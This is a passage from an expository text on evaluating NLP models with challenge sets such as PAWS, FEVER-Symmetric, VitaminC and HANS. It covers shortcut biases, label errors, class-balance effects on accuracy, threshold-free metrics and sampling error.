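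BERT's original failure was therefore mostly due to missing training examples. It could learn to use word order, but QQP had almost no examples that required it. The bag-of-words model trained on the same new examples and gained only one point, because it can barely represent word order.

The scores in the middle of the table are harder to interpret. DA ignores word order, yet its score rose from 33.3% to 67.4%. A model that rejected every PAWS-QQP pair would score about 69%, so DA may only have learned to reject pairs with high overlap.

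A further experiment on PAWS-Wiki separates the two causes better. DA scored 57.1% after training on the human-labelled pairs. When Zhang and colleagues gave it word representations from a BiLSTM, which encode word order, it scored 68.6%. Pretraining this version on a much larger set of automatically labelled pairs raised its score to 88.8%. The same pretraining did not help the original DA, which scored 55.8%. So the network needed both a way to represent word order and enough examples in which order mattered.

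Large-scale pre-training was not essential. DIIN has only 590,000 parameters and uses no pre-trained language model, but it came within about a point of BERT on PAWS-QQP. The two models still made different mistakes. DIIN correctly classified 280 of 687 PAWS-Wiki pairs that BERT got wrong.

### How far training on PAWS transfers

The 85.0% score has the same weakness as BERT's perfect HANS score after training on HANS templates, since the same program made the training and test pairs. Training on one part of PAWS and testing on the other is a little more demanding. Adding the Wikipedia pairs to QQP raised DIIN's area under the precision-recall curve on PAWS-QQP from 32.4% to 58.5%, while adding the Quora pairs raised it to 77.8%. So some of what the model learned was specific to the source of the sentences.

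Results outside PAWS are worse. In *PARAPHRASUS*, Michail, Clematide and Opitz (2024) fine-tuned XLM-R, a multilingual relative of RoBERTa, on PAWS-Wiki alone and tested it on ten datasets. Its error rate was 15.2% on PAWS-X, a translated version of PAWS, but 54.1% on 338 pairs of very similar sentences from another source, which is worse than rejecting every pair. It also accepted as paraphrases 46.6% of a set of sentence pairs that people had rated as clearly different in meaning. Llama 3 8B, a small language model that was prompted without fine-tuning, had a higher error rate on PAWS-X (44.7%) but a lower average across the whole benchmark (20.9%, compared with 27.5% for XLM-R).

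One possible reason for the poor transfer is that PAWS contains no ordinary non-paraphrases. The sentences in each negative pair have nearly the same wording, so a model trained only on PAWS gets no examples of sentences that differ in both wording and meaning. Michail and colleagues tested this idea by replacing one sentence with a random one in some of the negative training pairs. The average error fell only slightly, from 27.5% to 26.3%, when they changed a quarter of the pairs, and rose to 36.8% when they changed three quarters. They found no definite explanation for the poor transfer. But they did not train their model on QQP, while Zhang and colleagues added PAWS to QQP, which has many ordinary negatives. It is safer to add PAWS to another training set than to train on it alone.

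### One FEVER pair turned into four

FEVER-Symmetric deals with claim-only bias. For each original claim and its evidence, Schuster and colleagues wrote a new claim and a new evidence sentence. The new pair has the same label as the original pair but expresses a contrary fact. Crossing the sentences gives two more pairs with the opposite label, as in this example:

| | Evidence: "He played point guard for the Lakers for 13 seasons" | Evidence: "He played for the Giants and no other team" |
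|---|---|---|
| Claim: "Magic Johnson did not play for the Lakers" | Refuted (the original pair) | Supported |
| Claim: "Magic Johnson played for the Lakers" | Supported | Refuted |

A claim-only model gives the same answer throughout each row. Since each row contains one supported and one refuted pair, the model gets one right and one wrong, and scores exactly 50% whatever cues it uses. The words "did not", for instance, no longer predict the refuted label. The columns have the same property, so a model that reads only the evidence also scores 50%.

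This holds for all four pairs, but the usual test leaves out the original one. Schuster and colleagues started from 239 FEVER pairs, which gave 956 pairs in total, of which 717 are new. Among the new pairs, each new claim still occurs with both labels, while each original claim occurs only with the label opposite to its FEVER label. Suppose that a claim-only model chooses between the two labels and gets a share a of the original claims right in FEVER. Its accuracy on the new pairs is then

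(1 + (1 − a)) / 3 = (2 − a) / 3

A biased model can score below 50% on the 717 pairs. A model that guesses at random has a = 0.5 and scores 50%, but one that labels every original claim correctly from its wording has a = 1 and scores 33.3%.

Schuster and colleagues drew the original pairs at random from those that NSMN had labelled correctly, so NSMN's errors on the new pairs can't be due to unusually hard originals. They also had two people label 285 of the 956 pairs, and the annotators agreed with the dataset's labels in 94% of cases.

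### What happened to models trained on FEVER

The ordinary development set could not reveal claim-only bias, because it has the same cues as the training set. For example, 87% of the training claims that contain "refused to" are labelled refuted, as are 97% of the development claims that contain it. Schuster and colleagues estimate that 34.3% of the refuted development claims contain at least one of the 1,000 two-word phrases most typical of that label in training. The figure for supported claims, whose typical phrases include "at least", is 32.8%.

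On three-label FEVER, DA scored only 52.1% with the evidence, compared with BERT's 61.7% without it. On the supported and refuted pairs alone, models that had the evidence scored as follows, in per cent:

| Model | FEVER development set | FEVER-Symmetric, 717 new pairs |
|---|---|---|
| NSMN | 81.8 | 58.7 |
| ESIM | 80.8 | 55.9 |
| BERT | 86.2 | 58.3 |

All three fell by more than 20 points. They still scored higher than a perfectly biased claim-only model (33.3%), so they must have used some of the evidence, but not enough to overcome the cues reliably.

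Part of the drop may come from what BERT learned from Wikipedia in pre-training. Much of the new evidence is false, such as a sentence that describes the Spanish-language network Telemundo as an English-language one, and BERT might reject the matching claim because it contradicts the pre-training data. Ignoring the evidence in this way is also a failure at the task, but a different one from relying on "did not". FEVER-Symmetric combines both failures in a single score.

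Schuster and colleagues tried to weaken the cues by giving more weight to some training examples, mainly claims whose label goes against their typical phrases. With these weights, the share of "did not" claims labelled refuted fell from 83% to 35%. Their slides show a similar change for "at least one", from 90% supported to 37%. Although the labels for these phrases were now nearly uniform, BERT's accuracy on FEVER-Symmetric rose only from 58.3% to 61.6%, and on FEVER it fell from 86.2% to 84.6%. In a later rerun with five seeds, which Schuster, Shah and colleagues published with the data, the gain was about the same but the loss on FEVER disappeared.

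### The two versions of FEVER-Symmetric

Version 1 of FEVER-Symmetric has 717 test pairs and no development set, so researchers could tune methods only on the test data. Version 2 adds new cases and divides them into 708 development pairs and 712 test pairs.

Scores on the two versions of FEVER-Symmetric are not directly comparable. Version 2 appears to keep the original pairs alongside the new cases, since its size, 712, is divisible by four but not by three. If so, a claim-only model scores 50% on version 2 but may score as little as 33.3% on version 1. When a paper reports "FEVER-Symmetric" without a version number, readers can't tell which of these baselines applies.

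### VitaminC and real changes of fact

FEVER-Symmetric is small, and people invented its contrasts. In *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence*, Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay (2021) applied the same idea to real Wikipedia edits. They collected about 200 million revisions and used a BERT classifier to choose about 305,000 edited sentences that seemed to change a fact. Annotators confirmed 107,056 of them. For each one, writers produced a claim that the old sentence supports and the new one refutes, and a second claim for which the reverse is true. Where an outright contradiction was impossible, they used the label "not enough info".

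In one FEVER-Symmetric example, an edit to the evidence raises Toyota Prius sales from 4.7 million to 5.264 million. One claim is that sales were below 5 million, and the other is that they were above it. The writers avoided copying figures between claims and evidence, because supported claims would then have shared more words with their evidence than refuted claims did.

The VitaminC dataset has 325,724 pairs from real edits and 163,180 synthetic pairs made from FEVER with the FEVER-Symmetric method. Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay tested ALBERT, a variant of BERT that shares parameters between its layers. The table gives the larger version's results in per cent. The last column is the share of FEVER claims for which the model changed its verdict when the evidence changed to contradict the original label.

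| Training data | FEVER | VitaminC, real edits | VitaminC, synthetic | FEVER-Symmetric | Verdict changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 96.5 | 58.6 | 84.2 | 87.1 | 64.6 |
| VitaminC | 76.0 | 88.6 | 93.8 | 94.8 | 89.6 |
| FEVER and VitaminC | 96.1 | 88.9 | 94.0 | 94.8 | 90.9 |

A model can score well on FEVER-Symmetric and still do poorly on real edits. In the first row, ALBERT trained on FEVER got 87.1% on FEVER-Symmetric, far above BERT's 58.3% in 2019 (although the set-ups differ), but only 58.6% on real edits. The "not enough info" label might partly explain the low score, because FEVER pairs such claims with loosely related sentences and VitaminC pairs them with closely matching ones. But only 21% of the real test pairs have that label, so even if ALBERT got all of them wrong, that would explain just over half of the 38-point drop.

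Adding VitaminC to the training data brought large gains on FEVER-Symmetric and on real edits, with almost no loss in performance on FEVER. The gain on FEVER-Symmetric is weaker evidence of general robustness than it seems, because a third of VitaminC comes from the same method and source as FEVER-Symmetric. The gain on real edits has a similar limitation, because VitaminC adds other real edits to the training data.

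Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay also used VitaminC to test an ALBERT model trained on PAWS. The model had to identify which Wikipedia edits change a fact, a task that seems close to telling paraphrases from non-paraphrases. Its F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) was 93.4% on PAWS but only 60.5% on the edits, lower than the 63.6% achieved by simply measuring how much of the sentence had changed. The researchers suspect that the swapped names in PAWS are too unlike the changes that Wikipedia editors make.

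*Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (2026) uses only the dataset's real edits that change a number, about 47% of the total. Its test set has 5,227 contrastive pairs, in which a single changed number in the evidence determines whether the same claim is true or false. It therefore tests numerical changes more specifically than the full dataset does, and neither PAWS nor FEVER-Symmetric was designed to isolate such changes.

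### What the two challenge sets leave untested

PAWS tests little besides sensitivity to word order, and it has no paraphrases that use very different words. In *ParaFusion*, Jayawardena and Yapa (2024) compared the grammatical structure of paraphrase pairs by breaking each sentence into the parts of its parse tree. In PAWS-Wiki, 47% of the distinct parts occur in only one of the two sentences, compared with 70% in QQP. A model could therefore do very well on PAWS and still reject most paraphrases that change the vocabulary. *Improving Paraphrase Detection with the Adversarial Paraphrasing Task* (2021) addresses this gap by collecting paraphrases with as little word overlap as possible.

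FEVER-Symmetric supplies the evidence, so it does not test whether a system can find it. *A Review on Fact Extraction and Verification* explains that the main score in the full FEVER task counts a supported or refuted claim as correct only if the system gives the right label and retrieves a complete set of evidence. A system that answers perfectly on FEVER-Symmetric could fail on most real claims because it retrieves the wrong pages.

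FEVER-Symmetric also doesn't test reasoning over several sentences. About 17% of FEVER claims need more than one sentence of evidence. For example, checking the claim that Claire Danes is married to an English actor requires one page that names her husband and another that gives his nationality. But the processed training data of Schuster and colleagues includes only claims that a single sentence can settle, and each FEVER-Symmetric pair has one evidence sentence.

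### Label errors in QQP, PAWS and VitaminC

Wrong labels limit how high even a perfect model can score. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) had several language models label 160 pairs from each of four datasets, including PAWS and VitaminC. Two experts then checked the pairs where the models' combined answer differed from the original label. In PAWS, the models disagreed with 22.5% of the 160 labels, and the experts concluded that 6.2% of the 160 were wrong. For VitaminC, the figures were 17.5% and 8.1%. The samples are small, and the estimated lower bounds on the share of wrong labels in the full datasets are 3.0% for PAWS and 4.4% for VitaminC.

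The method can miss errors, because experts did not check pairs whose labels the models agreed with. It also favours language models, since every correction moves a label towards their combined answer. Across the four datasets, the corrected labels raised GPT-4's accuracy from 73% to 83% and lowered that of DeBERTa-v3, a model fine-tuned on the original labels, from 76% to 73%. Two of these datasets have error rates of 17% and 21%, so the changes on PAWS alone were probably smaller.

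BERT scores only 33.5% on PAWS-QQP, so a 6% error rate in the labels would not change the conclusion that it fails there. But that error rate would limit a perfect model to about 94%, and BERT reached 91.9% on PAWS-Wiki when trained with the extra automatically labelled pairs. Small differences between models in that range may reflect label errors.

Michail and colleagues give an example of a doubtful label in PAWS. One sentence says that there were 568 wz.1902 guns in the Polish inventory, and the other says that 568 Polish guns were in the inventory of wz. 1902. PAWS labels them non-paraphrases, but Llama 3 labeled them paraphrases with all three prompts, apparently because it treated wz.1902 as a type of gun in both. However, when Michail and colleagues replaced the PAWS training labels with Llama's, the resulting models did worse on their benchmark, so most of the original labels are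 probably sound.

Label errors are harder to define in QQP. *Finding Friends and Flipping Frenemies* (2020) treats the questions as a network and looks for contradictions between labels. For example, if question A duplicates B and B duplicates C, then A should duplicate C. The paper found only 88 problematic labels in the training set and two in the test set, but its method misses wrong labels that don't conflict with others.

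*Extracting and filtering paraphrases by bridging natural language inference and paraphrasing* (2021) counts two sentences as paraphrases only if they have the same meaning. This stricter definition filters out a relatively large number of QQP's positive pairs, many of which have the same intent but don't express identical concepts. Their labels may still be correct for Quora's purpose, which was to merge questions that the same answers would satisfy. Whether two questions are paraphrases is also a matter of degree. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025) provides 500 QQP pairs for a shared task, which four people rated separately on a scale from −5 to 5.

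This difference affects the usual comparison between QQP and PAWS-QQP. A model trained on QQP learns to accept questions with the same intent, while the PAWS judges decided whether two questions were paraphrases. Some of the model's errors on PAWS-QQP could therefore come from applying Quora's looser standard. But that standard can't explain many of the clear cases, because the two questions also differ in intent. For example, asking whether a bad person can become good has a different intent from asking whether a good person can become bad.

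## How class balance and labels change the meaning of accuracy

The scores in the last two sections depend on the mix of labels in the test set as well as on the model. Accuracy is an average of the accuracies on the separate classes, in which each class counts according to its base rate, the share of the test set that belongs to it:

accuracy = π₁ · a₁ + π₂ · a₂ + …

Here π₁ is the base rate of the first class and a₁ is the share of its pairs that the model labels correctly. The per-class accuracies describe the model's behaviour. Overall accuracy also depends on the base rates, which come from whoever built the test set, so the same behaviour can score high on one test set and low on another.

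### One HANS score, different models

Half the pairs in HANS are entailment and half are not. A model that gets 97% of the entailment pairs and 23% of the others right scores 0.5 × 97 + 0.5 × 23 = 60%, the same as a model that gets 60% of each class right. The first model labels 87% of all pairs as entailment, while the second makes equally many mistakes on each class.

An overall accuracy near 50% can hide a strong preference for one label. The per-class results of McCoy and colleagues give overall accuracies of 50.3% for DA, 50.2% for ESIM, 50.7% for SPINN and 54.7% for BERT. These models strongly prefer "entailment", but a coin flip, which has no such preference, would score about the same.

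Many papers still report only the average over both labels. *Mind the Trade-off* (Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych, 2020) reports a mean accuracy of 61.1% on HANS for five BERT models fine-tuned on MNLI. It breaks this down by heuristic (72.4%, 52.7% and 57.9%) but not by label. If these models accepted 97% of the entailment pairs, as the original BERT did, they rejected only about 25% of the non-entailment pairs. But the published averages are also consistent with a smaller gap between the two labels.

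One extra number would settle the matter. Let A be the accuracy on HANS and q the share of all pairs for which the model answers "entailment". Because the classes are equal in size,

accuracy on entailment pairs = A + q − 0.5

accuracy on non-entailment pairs = A − q + 0.5

*When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) reports q for models trained on either plain text or AMR, a graph notation for the meaning of a sentence. When tested on text and AMR together, these models answered "entailment" for more than 96% of HANS pairs. They therefore got at most 8% of the non-entailment pairs right, so their accuracy was at most 54%.

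### Class shares and constant answers

The simplest baseline for any test set is a model that always gives the same answer. Its accuracy is the share of examples for which that answer is correct. The table uses the class shares that Liu and colleagues list.

| Test set | Class shares | Best constant answer | Class shares in the usual training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, matched development set | Entailment 35.4%, contradiction 32.7%, neutral 31.8% | 35.4% | One third each |
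| HANS | Entailment 50%, non-entailment 50% | 50% | MNLI, as above |
| QQP development set | Duplicate 36.8%, non-duplicate 63.2% | 63.2% | Duplicate 36.9%, non-duplicate 63.1% |
| PAWS-QQP | Duplicate 28.2%, non-duplicate 71.8% | 71.8% | QQP, as above |
| PAWS-Wiki | Duplicate 44.2%, non-duplicate 55.8% | 55.8% | QQP, as above |
| FEVER, processed evaluation set | Supported 47.9%, refuted 52.1% | 52.1% | Supported 41.4%, refuted 17.2%, not enough info 41.4% |
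| FEVER-Symmetric, version 1 | Supported 52.9%, refuted 47.1% | 52.9% | FEVER, as above |
| FEVER-Symmetric, version 2 | Supported 50%, refuted 50% | 50% | FEVER, as above |

Version 1 of FEVER-Symmetric has slightly more supported pairs than refuted ones. Schuster and colleagues started from 99 supported and 140 refuted pairs. Each original pair leads to three new pairs, one with the same label and two with the opposite label. This makes 99 + 2 × 140 = 379 supported pairs out of 717, so always answering "supported" would score 52.9%. BERT's 58.3% is 5.4 points higher. The even split of version 2 is consistent with the earlier inference that it keeps the original pairs, since an original pair and its three new pairs always include two of each label.

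### PAWS-QQP, worked in full

Of the 677 pairs in the PAWS-QQP test set, 191 are duplicates and 486 are not. A model that labels every pair a duplicate, as a pure overlap shortcut would, scores 28.2%, while one that labels every pair a non-duplicate scores 71.8% without using the questions' meaning either.

BERT trained on QQP scored 33.5%, or 227 correct answers. If it accepted all 191 duplicates, the remaining 36 correct answers are non-duplicates that it rejected:

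(33.5 − 28.2) / 71.8 = 7.4%

The real figure would be a little higher if BERT missed some duplicates. Utama and colleagues' own BERT models were 96.9% accurate on duplicates and 9.8% accurate on non-duplicates. With duplicates making up 28.2% of pairs, that comes to 34.4% overall, close to the published score.

Zhang and colleagues report that 31.3% of PAWS-QQP pairs are duplicates, but that figure covers the training and development pairs together. Models are scored only on the 677 development pairs, where labelling every pair a duplicate gives 28.2% accuracy and labelling every pair a non-duplicate gives 71.8%. ESIM reached 66.5% after training on PAWS pairs and DA reached 67.4%, both below the 71.8% baseline.

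Utama and colleagues report another score that looks better than it is. They added 2,500 PAWS pairs to the QQP training data and tested BERT on the other 10,000 or so, where it scored 71.63%, more than twice the usual 33.5%. But if the test pairs have the same class shares as PAWS-QQP as a whole, labelling them all non-duplicates would score about 69%. As BERT's accuracy on the non-duplicates rose, its accuracy on the duplicates slowly fell.

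### What a threshold-free measure adds

Papers often describe BERT's 33.5% as worse than chance, meaning a coin flip. The model may be unable to tell duplicates from non-duplicates, or it may rank them correctly but apply the wrong cutoff. A model that gave every duplicate a score of 0.99 and every non-duplicate 0.95 would label every pair a duplicate at the usual cutoff of 0.5, for an accuracy of 28.2%. A cutoff of 0.97 would raise its accuracy to 100%.

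The area under the precision-recall curve distinguishes these cases because it does not depend on one cutoff. Precision is the share of accepted pairs that really are duplicates, and recall is the share of duplicates that the model accepts. Lowering the cutoff step by step gives a precision for every level of recall. If π is the base rate of duplicates, t the share of duplicates accepted and f the share of non-duplicates accepted, then

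precision = π · t / (π · t + (1 − π) · f)

A model that assigns scores at random accepts both classes at the same rate, so t = f and the precision is π at every cutoff. So the random baseline for the area is the base rate, as *Precision-Recall Curve (PRC) Classification Trees* (2020) states, not 50%. Even a good model's curve ends at the base rate, because a cutoff low enough to reach full recall accepts every pair. *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (2025) derives this end point formally.

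For the six models of Zhang and colleagues, the areas on PAWS-QQP are as follows, in per cent:

| Model | Trained on QQP | Trained on QQP and PAWS-QQP |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 28.2 | 28.2 |
| Bag of words | 27.1 | 27.3 |
| BiLSTM | 37.9 | 52.3 |
| ESIM | 26.9 | 48.1 |
| DA | 26.3 | 51.1 |
| DIIN | 32.4 | 77.8 |
| BERT | 35.1 | 83.1 |

BERT's area of 35.1% is only seven points above the random baseline. It ranks duplicates slightly higher than non-duplicates, but no cutoff would make it a good classifier. The bag-of-words model, ESIM and DA are one or two points below the baseline. With only 191 duplicates in the test, a gap this small doesn't show that they rank non-duplicates higher.

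The models also rank differently by area than by accuracy. Among those trained only on QQP, ESIM had the highest accuracy, 38.9%, but its area was below the random baseline. It apparently rejected more pairs than the others did, but not the right ones.

After training on PAWS pairs, DA could have reached its accuracy just by learning to reject pairs with high word overlap. Its area under the curve of 51.1% shows that it learned something more, perhaps which words tend to occur in questions that keep their meaning after a swap.

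Areas under the precision-recall curve are not directly comparable across test sets when the random baselines differ. DIIN trained on QQP has an area of 46.0% on PAWS-Wiki and 32.4% on PAWS-QQP. The baselines are 44.2% and 28.2%, so DIIN is 1.8 points above random on PAWS-Wiki and 4.2 points above random on PAWS-QQP. *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves* (2020) shows how precision at a fixed recall changes with the ratio of the two classes.

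The shares t and f do not depend on that ratio. *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (2020) uses this fact to convert precision from one class balance to another. For the BERT models of Utama and colleagues, t is 96.9% and f is 90.2%. The conversion gives a precision of 29.7% when 28.2% of the pairs are duplicates and 51.8% when half of them are, although t and f are the same in both cases. The ROC curve plots t against f, and random scores give an area of 50% under it on any test set. This area is the easier measure for comparing test sets with different class shares.

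### Why weighted F1 does not solve the problem

Liu and colleagues were aware that PAWS-QQP is unbalanced, and used a weighted F1 score instead of accuracy. F1 for one class is the harmonic mean of its precision and recall:

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

They compute this for duplicates and for non-duplicates, then average the two values using the base rates as weights, so the class with 71.8% of the pairs still dominates the result. The table shows the results, in per cent, for four simple cases on the 677 pairs.

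| Behaviour | Accuracy | Weighted F1 | Unweighted mean of the two class accuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts every pair | 28.2 | 12.4 | 50.0 |
| Accepts every duplicate and rejects 36 non-duplicates | 33.5 | 22.9 | 53.7 |
| Flips a coin | 50.0 | 52.5 | 50.0 |
| Rejects every pair | 71.8 | 60.0 | 50.0 |

Weighted F1 ranks the four in the same order as accuracy, but the gap between the two constant answers is 47.6 points with weighted F1 and 43.6 with accuracy. Balanced accuracy, the unweighted mean, is 50% for every constant answer and shows that the second model is slightly better than a coin flip.

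Liu and colleagues' experiments on removing weights from BERT show the weakness of weighted F1. Of five versions with 90% of the weights removed, the one with the lowest F1 on QQP (71.6%) had the highest on PAWS-QQP (55.7%), while the one with the highest on QQP (79.5%) reached only 46.6% on PAWS-QQP. A model that is worse at the task answers more randomly, and random answers score higher on PAWS-QQP than mostly answering "duplicate". All five versions scored below the 60.0% that a model gets there by labeling every pair "not duplicate".

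Liu and colleagues noticed this and advise accepting an improvement on PAWS only if performance on QQP has not dropped much. That rule excludes models that have forgotten the task. It is less useful for catching a model that still handles ordinary QQP pairs well but has become more likely to label any high-overlap pairs as non-duplicates. Detecting that change requires separate accuracies for duplicates and non-duplicates.

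### Reducing three MNLI labels to two

HANS has two labels instead of MNLI's three because McCoy and colleagues merged "neutral" and "contradiction", which were often hard to distinguish in their templates. For example, if "The judge helped the actor" is true, the actor may have helped the judge too, which makes "The actor helped the judge" neutral. But the first sentence also suggests that the actor did not help the judge, so an MNLI annotator might choose contradiction.

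A researcher can convert a model's three-label answers to entailment or non-entailment in two ways. The first takes the most probable label and counts neutral or contradiction as non-entailment. The second adds the probabilities of neutral and contradiction and compares the sum with the probability of entailment. If a model gives entailment 0.40, neutral 0.35 and contradiction 0.25, the first method yields entailment, but the second yields non-entailment because neutral and contradiction add up to 0.60.

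The two methods disagree only when entailment is the most probable label but has a probability below 0.5. Summing then changes the answer to non-entailment, so it can raise a model's accuracy on the non-entailment half of HANS and lower it on the entailment half, but never the reverse.

McCoy and colleagues used the first method and found little difference, since their models almost always gave one label a probability above 0.5. This may not hold for less confident models. Utama and colleagues' training method deliberately lowers a model's confidence on examples that a shortcut can solve, and in the extreme case its training target gives each MNLI label a probability of one third. On HANS pairs, such a model could well give entailment a probability of 0.40, and the choice of merging method could then change the prediction. A paper testing this kind of training method therefore needs to report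 how it merged the labels.

McCoy and colleagues also tried merging the labels before training. BERT then got 4%, 2% and 20% of the non-entailment pairs right for the three heuristics, compared with 16%, 4% and 16% when they merged the labels afterwards. They consider the results similar. Two thirds of the training pairs were now labelled non-entailment, so a model that defaulted to the more common label would have done well on the non-entailment test pairs. BERT still labelled nearly all of them entailment, so a simple preference for the most frequent training label cannot explain its failure.

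Merging neutral and contradiction into non-entailment also changes the accuracy a model can get by guessing. A model that picks one of the three MNLI labels at random gets 33.3% of the HANS entailment pairs and 66.7% of the non-entailment pairs right. Its overall accuracy is still 50%, but a non-entailment accuracy of 67% would not be evidence of understanding.

### The missing FEVER label

FEVER models usually learn three labels, but FEVER-Symmetric has only "supported" and "refuted". Schuster and colleagues left out "not enough info" because such cases are easy to generate. In *Coarse-to-Fine Memory Matching for Joint Retrieval and Classification*, Schmaltz and Beam (2020) train on three classes and use the symmetric sets as two-class tests. If a model can still predict the third label, that prediction is always wrong. Guessing uniformly among three labels then scores 33.3% on average,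 compared with 50% when guessing between two.

This matters for very low scores. One of the heavily reduced BERT versions of Liu and colleagues scored 27.5% on version 1 of FEVER-Symmetric and 29.8% on version 2. A reader who takes 50% as chance might conclude that the claims had badly misled the model. But on complete groups of four, a claim-only model that never answers "not enough info" scores exactly 50%. A model that guesses in the proportions of the training labels would score

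0.5 × 41.4 + 0.5 × 17.2 = 29.3%

on version 2, very close to the observed figure. The low score is therefore more likely to come from frequent "not enough info" answers than from claim-only bias.

Some of those answers may be understandable. For the training claims with this label, Schuster and colleagues took evidence sentences from the retrieval component of NSMN, so the sentences are often related to the claim without settling it. In the symmetric test, the sentence "He played for the Giants and no other team" settles whether Magic Johnson played for the Lakers but never mentions the Lakers, so a model could easily mistake it for inconclusive evidence.

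FEVER-Symmetric contains only supported and refuted claims, so an evaluator testing a three-label model on it can either count "not enough info" as an error or ignore it and take the more probable of the other two labels. If the model assigns probabilities of 0.30 to supported, 0.25 to refuted and 0.45 to not enough info, the first rule counts an error whatever the true label, while the second gives "supported". The second rule is closer to the purpose of FEVER-Symmetric because it tests only the choice between the two verdicts, whereas the first also tests whether the model recognises that the evidence is sufficient. An evaluator could also train on supported and refuted claims alone, but that produces a different model.

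The choice of labels affects the in-distribution score as well. NSMN scored 69.7% on the three-label FEVER development set and 81.8% on its supported and refuted claims. Each label makes up a third of the set, so if both scores come from the same predictions, NSMN got only about 45% of the "not enough info" claims right. Two-label and three-label FEVER scores from different papers therefore do not measure the same ability.

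### When the class shares change between training and test

The FEVER development data resemble the training data in their text but not in their class shares. In the original training split described by Thorne and colleagues, 55% of the claims are supported, 20% are refuted and 25% have the third label. *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* (2018) reports that the organisers balanced the development and test sets by randomly discarding claims from the larger classes. In the processed version, the share of refuted pairs rises from 17.2% in training to 52.1% in evaluation. A model that favours common labels when unsure will therefore lose more accuracy through errors on refuted claims, even though the claims themselves have not changed.

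If a test has two labels, changing only the proportion of each class shifts the best cutoff but not the ranking of the examples. *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves* therefore notes that the class ratio in the training data should not affect a probabilistic classifier's test curves.

Duplicates make up 36.9% of QQP and 28.2% of PAWS-QQP, so the odds of a duplicate are about two thirds as high in PAWS-QQP. If nothing else had changed, the best cutoff for predicting a duplicate would rise from 0.5 to about 0.6. That change is too small to explain why BERT labels nine out of ten non-duplicates in PAWS-QQP as duplicates. The cause must be the swapped pairs, as BERT's low area under the precision-recall curve also suggests.

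### What to report

Utama and colleagues report PAWS results separately for duplicates and non-duplicates. The table shows them for BERT and for three debiasing methods, which are changes to training meant to reduce a model's reliance on a shortcut. The last two columns are calculated from the first two, using a base rate of 28.2% for duplicates. All figures are percentages.

| Training | Duplicates | Non-duplicates | Overall accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
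|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard BERT | 96.9 | 9.8 | 34.4 | 53.4 |
| Confidence regularisation | 91.0 | 19.8 | 39.9 | 55.4 |
| Product of experts | 71.0 | 49.9 | 55.9 | 60.5 |
| Learned-mixin | 69.7 | 51.7 | 56.8 | 60.7 |
| Reject every pair | 0.0 | 100.0 | 71.8 | 50.0 |

Learned-mixin improves on standard BERT by 22 points in overall accuracy but only about seven in balanced accuracy, because it gained 42 points on non-duplicates and lost 27 on duplicates. The improvement is real, but most of the 22 points come from labeling more pairs as non-duplicates on a test where most pairs are non-duplicates. On QQP, the same method reduced accuracy on duplicates from 88.4% to 77.5% and barely changed accuracy on non-duplicates (92.5% to 91.9%).

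A table of robustness results should start with the accuracy on each class and the number of pairs in it, for both the in-distribution set and the challenge set. It should also include the accuracy from giving every pair the same label, so that readers can interpret 67% on PAWS-QQP without looking up the class shares. For QQP and PAWS, one threshold-free measure is worth adding, either the area under the precision-recall curve, with the base rate beside it, or the area under the ROC curve. HANS results need a note on how the three labels were converted to two. For FEVER-Symmetric, the most useful addition is the share of pairs that the model labelled "not enough info" and the rule for scoring them.

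## Sampling error, repeated training runs and the choice of checkpoint

Even a score broken down fully by class depends partly on chance. It would have been different with other test pairs, another training run, or a checkpoint from another point in training.

### The size of the test set

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the test questions as a random draw from an unlimited supply of similar questions. A model with accuracy p on n questions then has a standard error of

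SE = √( p · (1 − p) / n )

and the range from 1.96 standard errors below the score to 1.96 above it is a 95% confidence interval. For a model that scores 60% on the 712 pairs of FEVER-Symmetric version 2, this gives √(0.6 × 0.4 / 712) = 0.018, or 1.8 points, and an interval from 56.4% to 63.6%. PAWS-QQP, with 677 pairs, has about the same error. For 60% on the 30,000 pairs of HANS, the formula gives only 0.3 points.

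The difference between two models has a larger error than either score. When Schuster and colleagues reweighted the FEVER training data, BERT's accuracy on 717 symmetric pairs rose from 58.3% to 61.6%. If the two scores came from separate samples, the error of the difference would be √(SE_A² + SE_B²) = 2.6 points, and the interval would run from −1.8 to 8.4. But both models answered the same pairs, and models tend to find the same pairs hard. Miller therefore recommends the paired version:

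SE_paired = √( SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 · r · SE_A · SE_B )

If we assume a correlation of r = 0.5 between the two models' scores on individual pairs, the interval narrows to between −0.3 and 6.9, which still includes zero. The later rerun with five seeds found a similar gain, so a single lucky training run is unlikely to explain it, but the rerun used the same test pairs and so could not reduce the sampling error. With r = 0.5 and one model per method, a test would need about 2,100 pairs, roughly three times the size of FEVER-Symmetric, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point gain. *evalci* (2026), which describes a Python library for such calculations, cites earlier work showing that many standard language test sets are too small to reliably detect the gains that papers claim.

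### Resampling HANS by template

The formula assumes that the pairs are independent, but the 1,000 HANS pairs from one template differ only in their words, so a model that gets one right will often get most of the others right too. After the first few dozen, the rest add little information about how the model handles other constructions.

Miller corrects for this with a clustered standard error, which accounts for the correlation between scores in the same group. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered error was three times the simple one. The effect on HANS is larger. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019) reports BERT's average accuracy on each template over 100 training runs. On the non-entailment templates, it ranges from about 0% to 45%, with a mean of about 15%. The simple formula gives this mean a standard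 error of 0.3 points, but the spread between the 15 templates implies about 4 points. For HANS as a whole, the standard error is about 2 points, roughly what 500 independent pairs would give.

A researcher can get this error for any model by resampling templates instead of pairs:

1. Calculate the model's accuracy on each of the 30 templates.
2. Draw 15 entailment templates at random from the 15 available, putting each one back after drawing it, and do the same for non-entailment.
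3. Average the 30 accuracies.
4. Repeat the second and third steps several thousand times. The standard deviation of the averages is the standard error.

Templates are drawn separately for each label because HANS fixes each label's share at one half. Drawing from all 30 templates together would give an error of nearly 8 points, mostly from samples with too many entailment templates. To compare two models, the researcher resamples the difference between their scores on each template.

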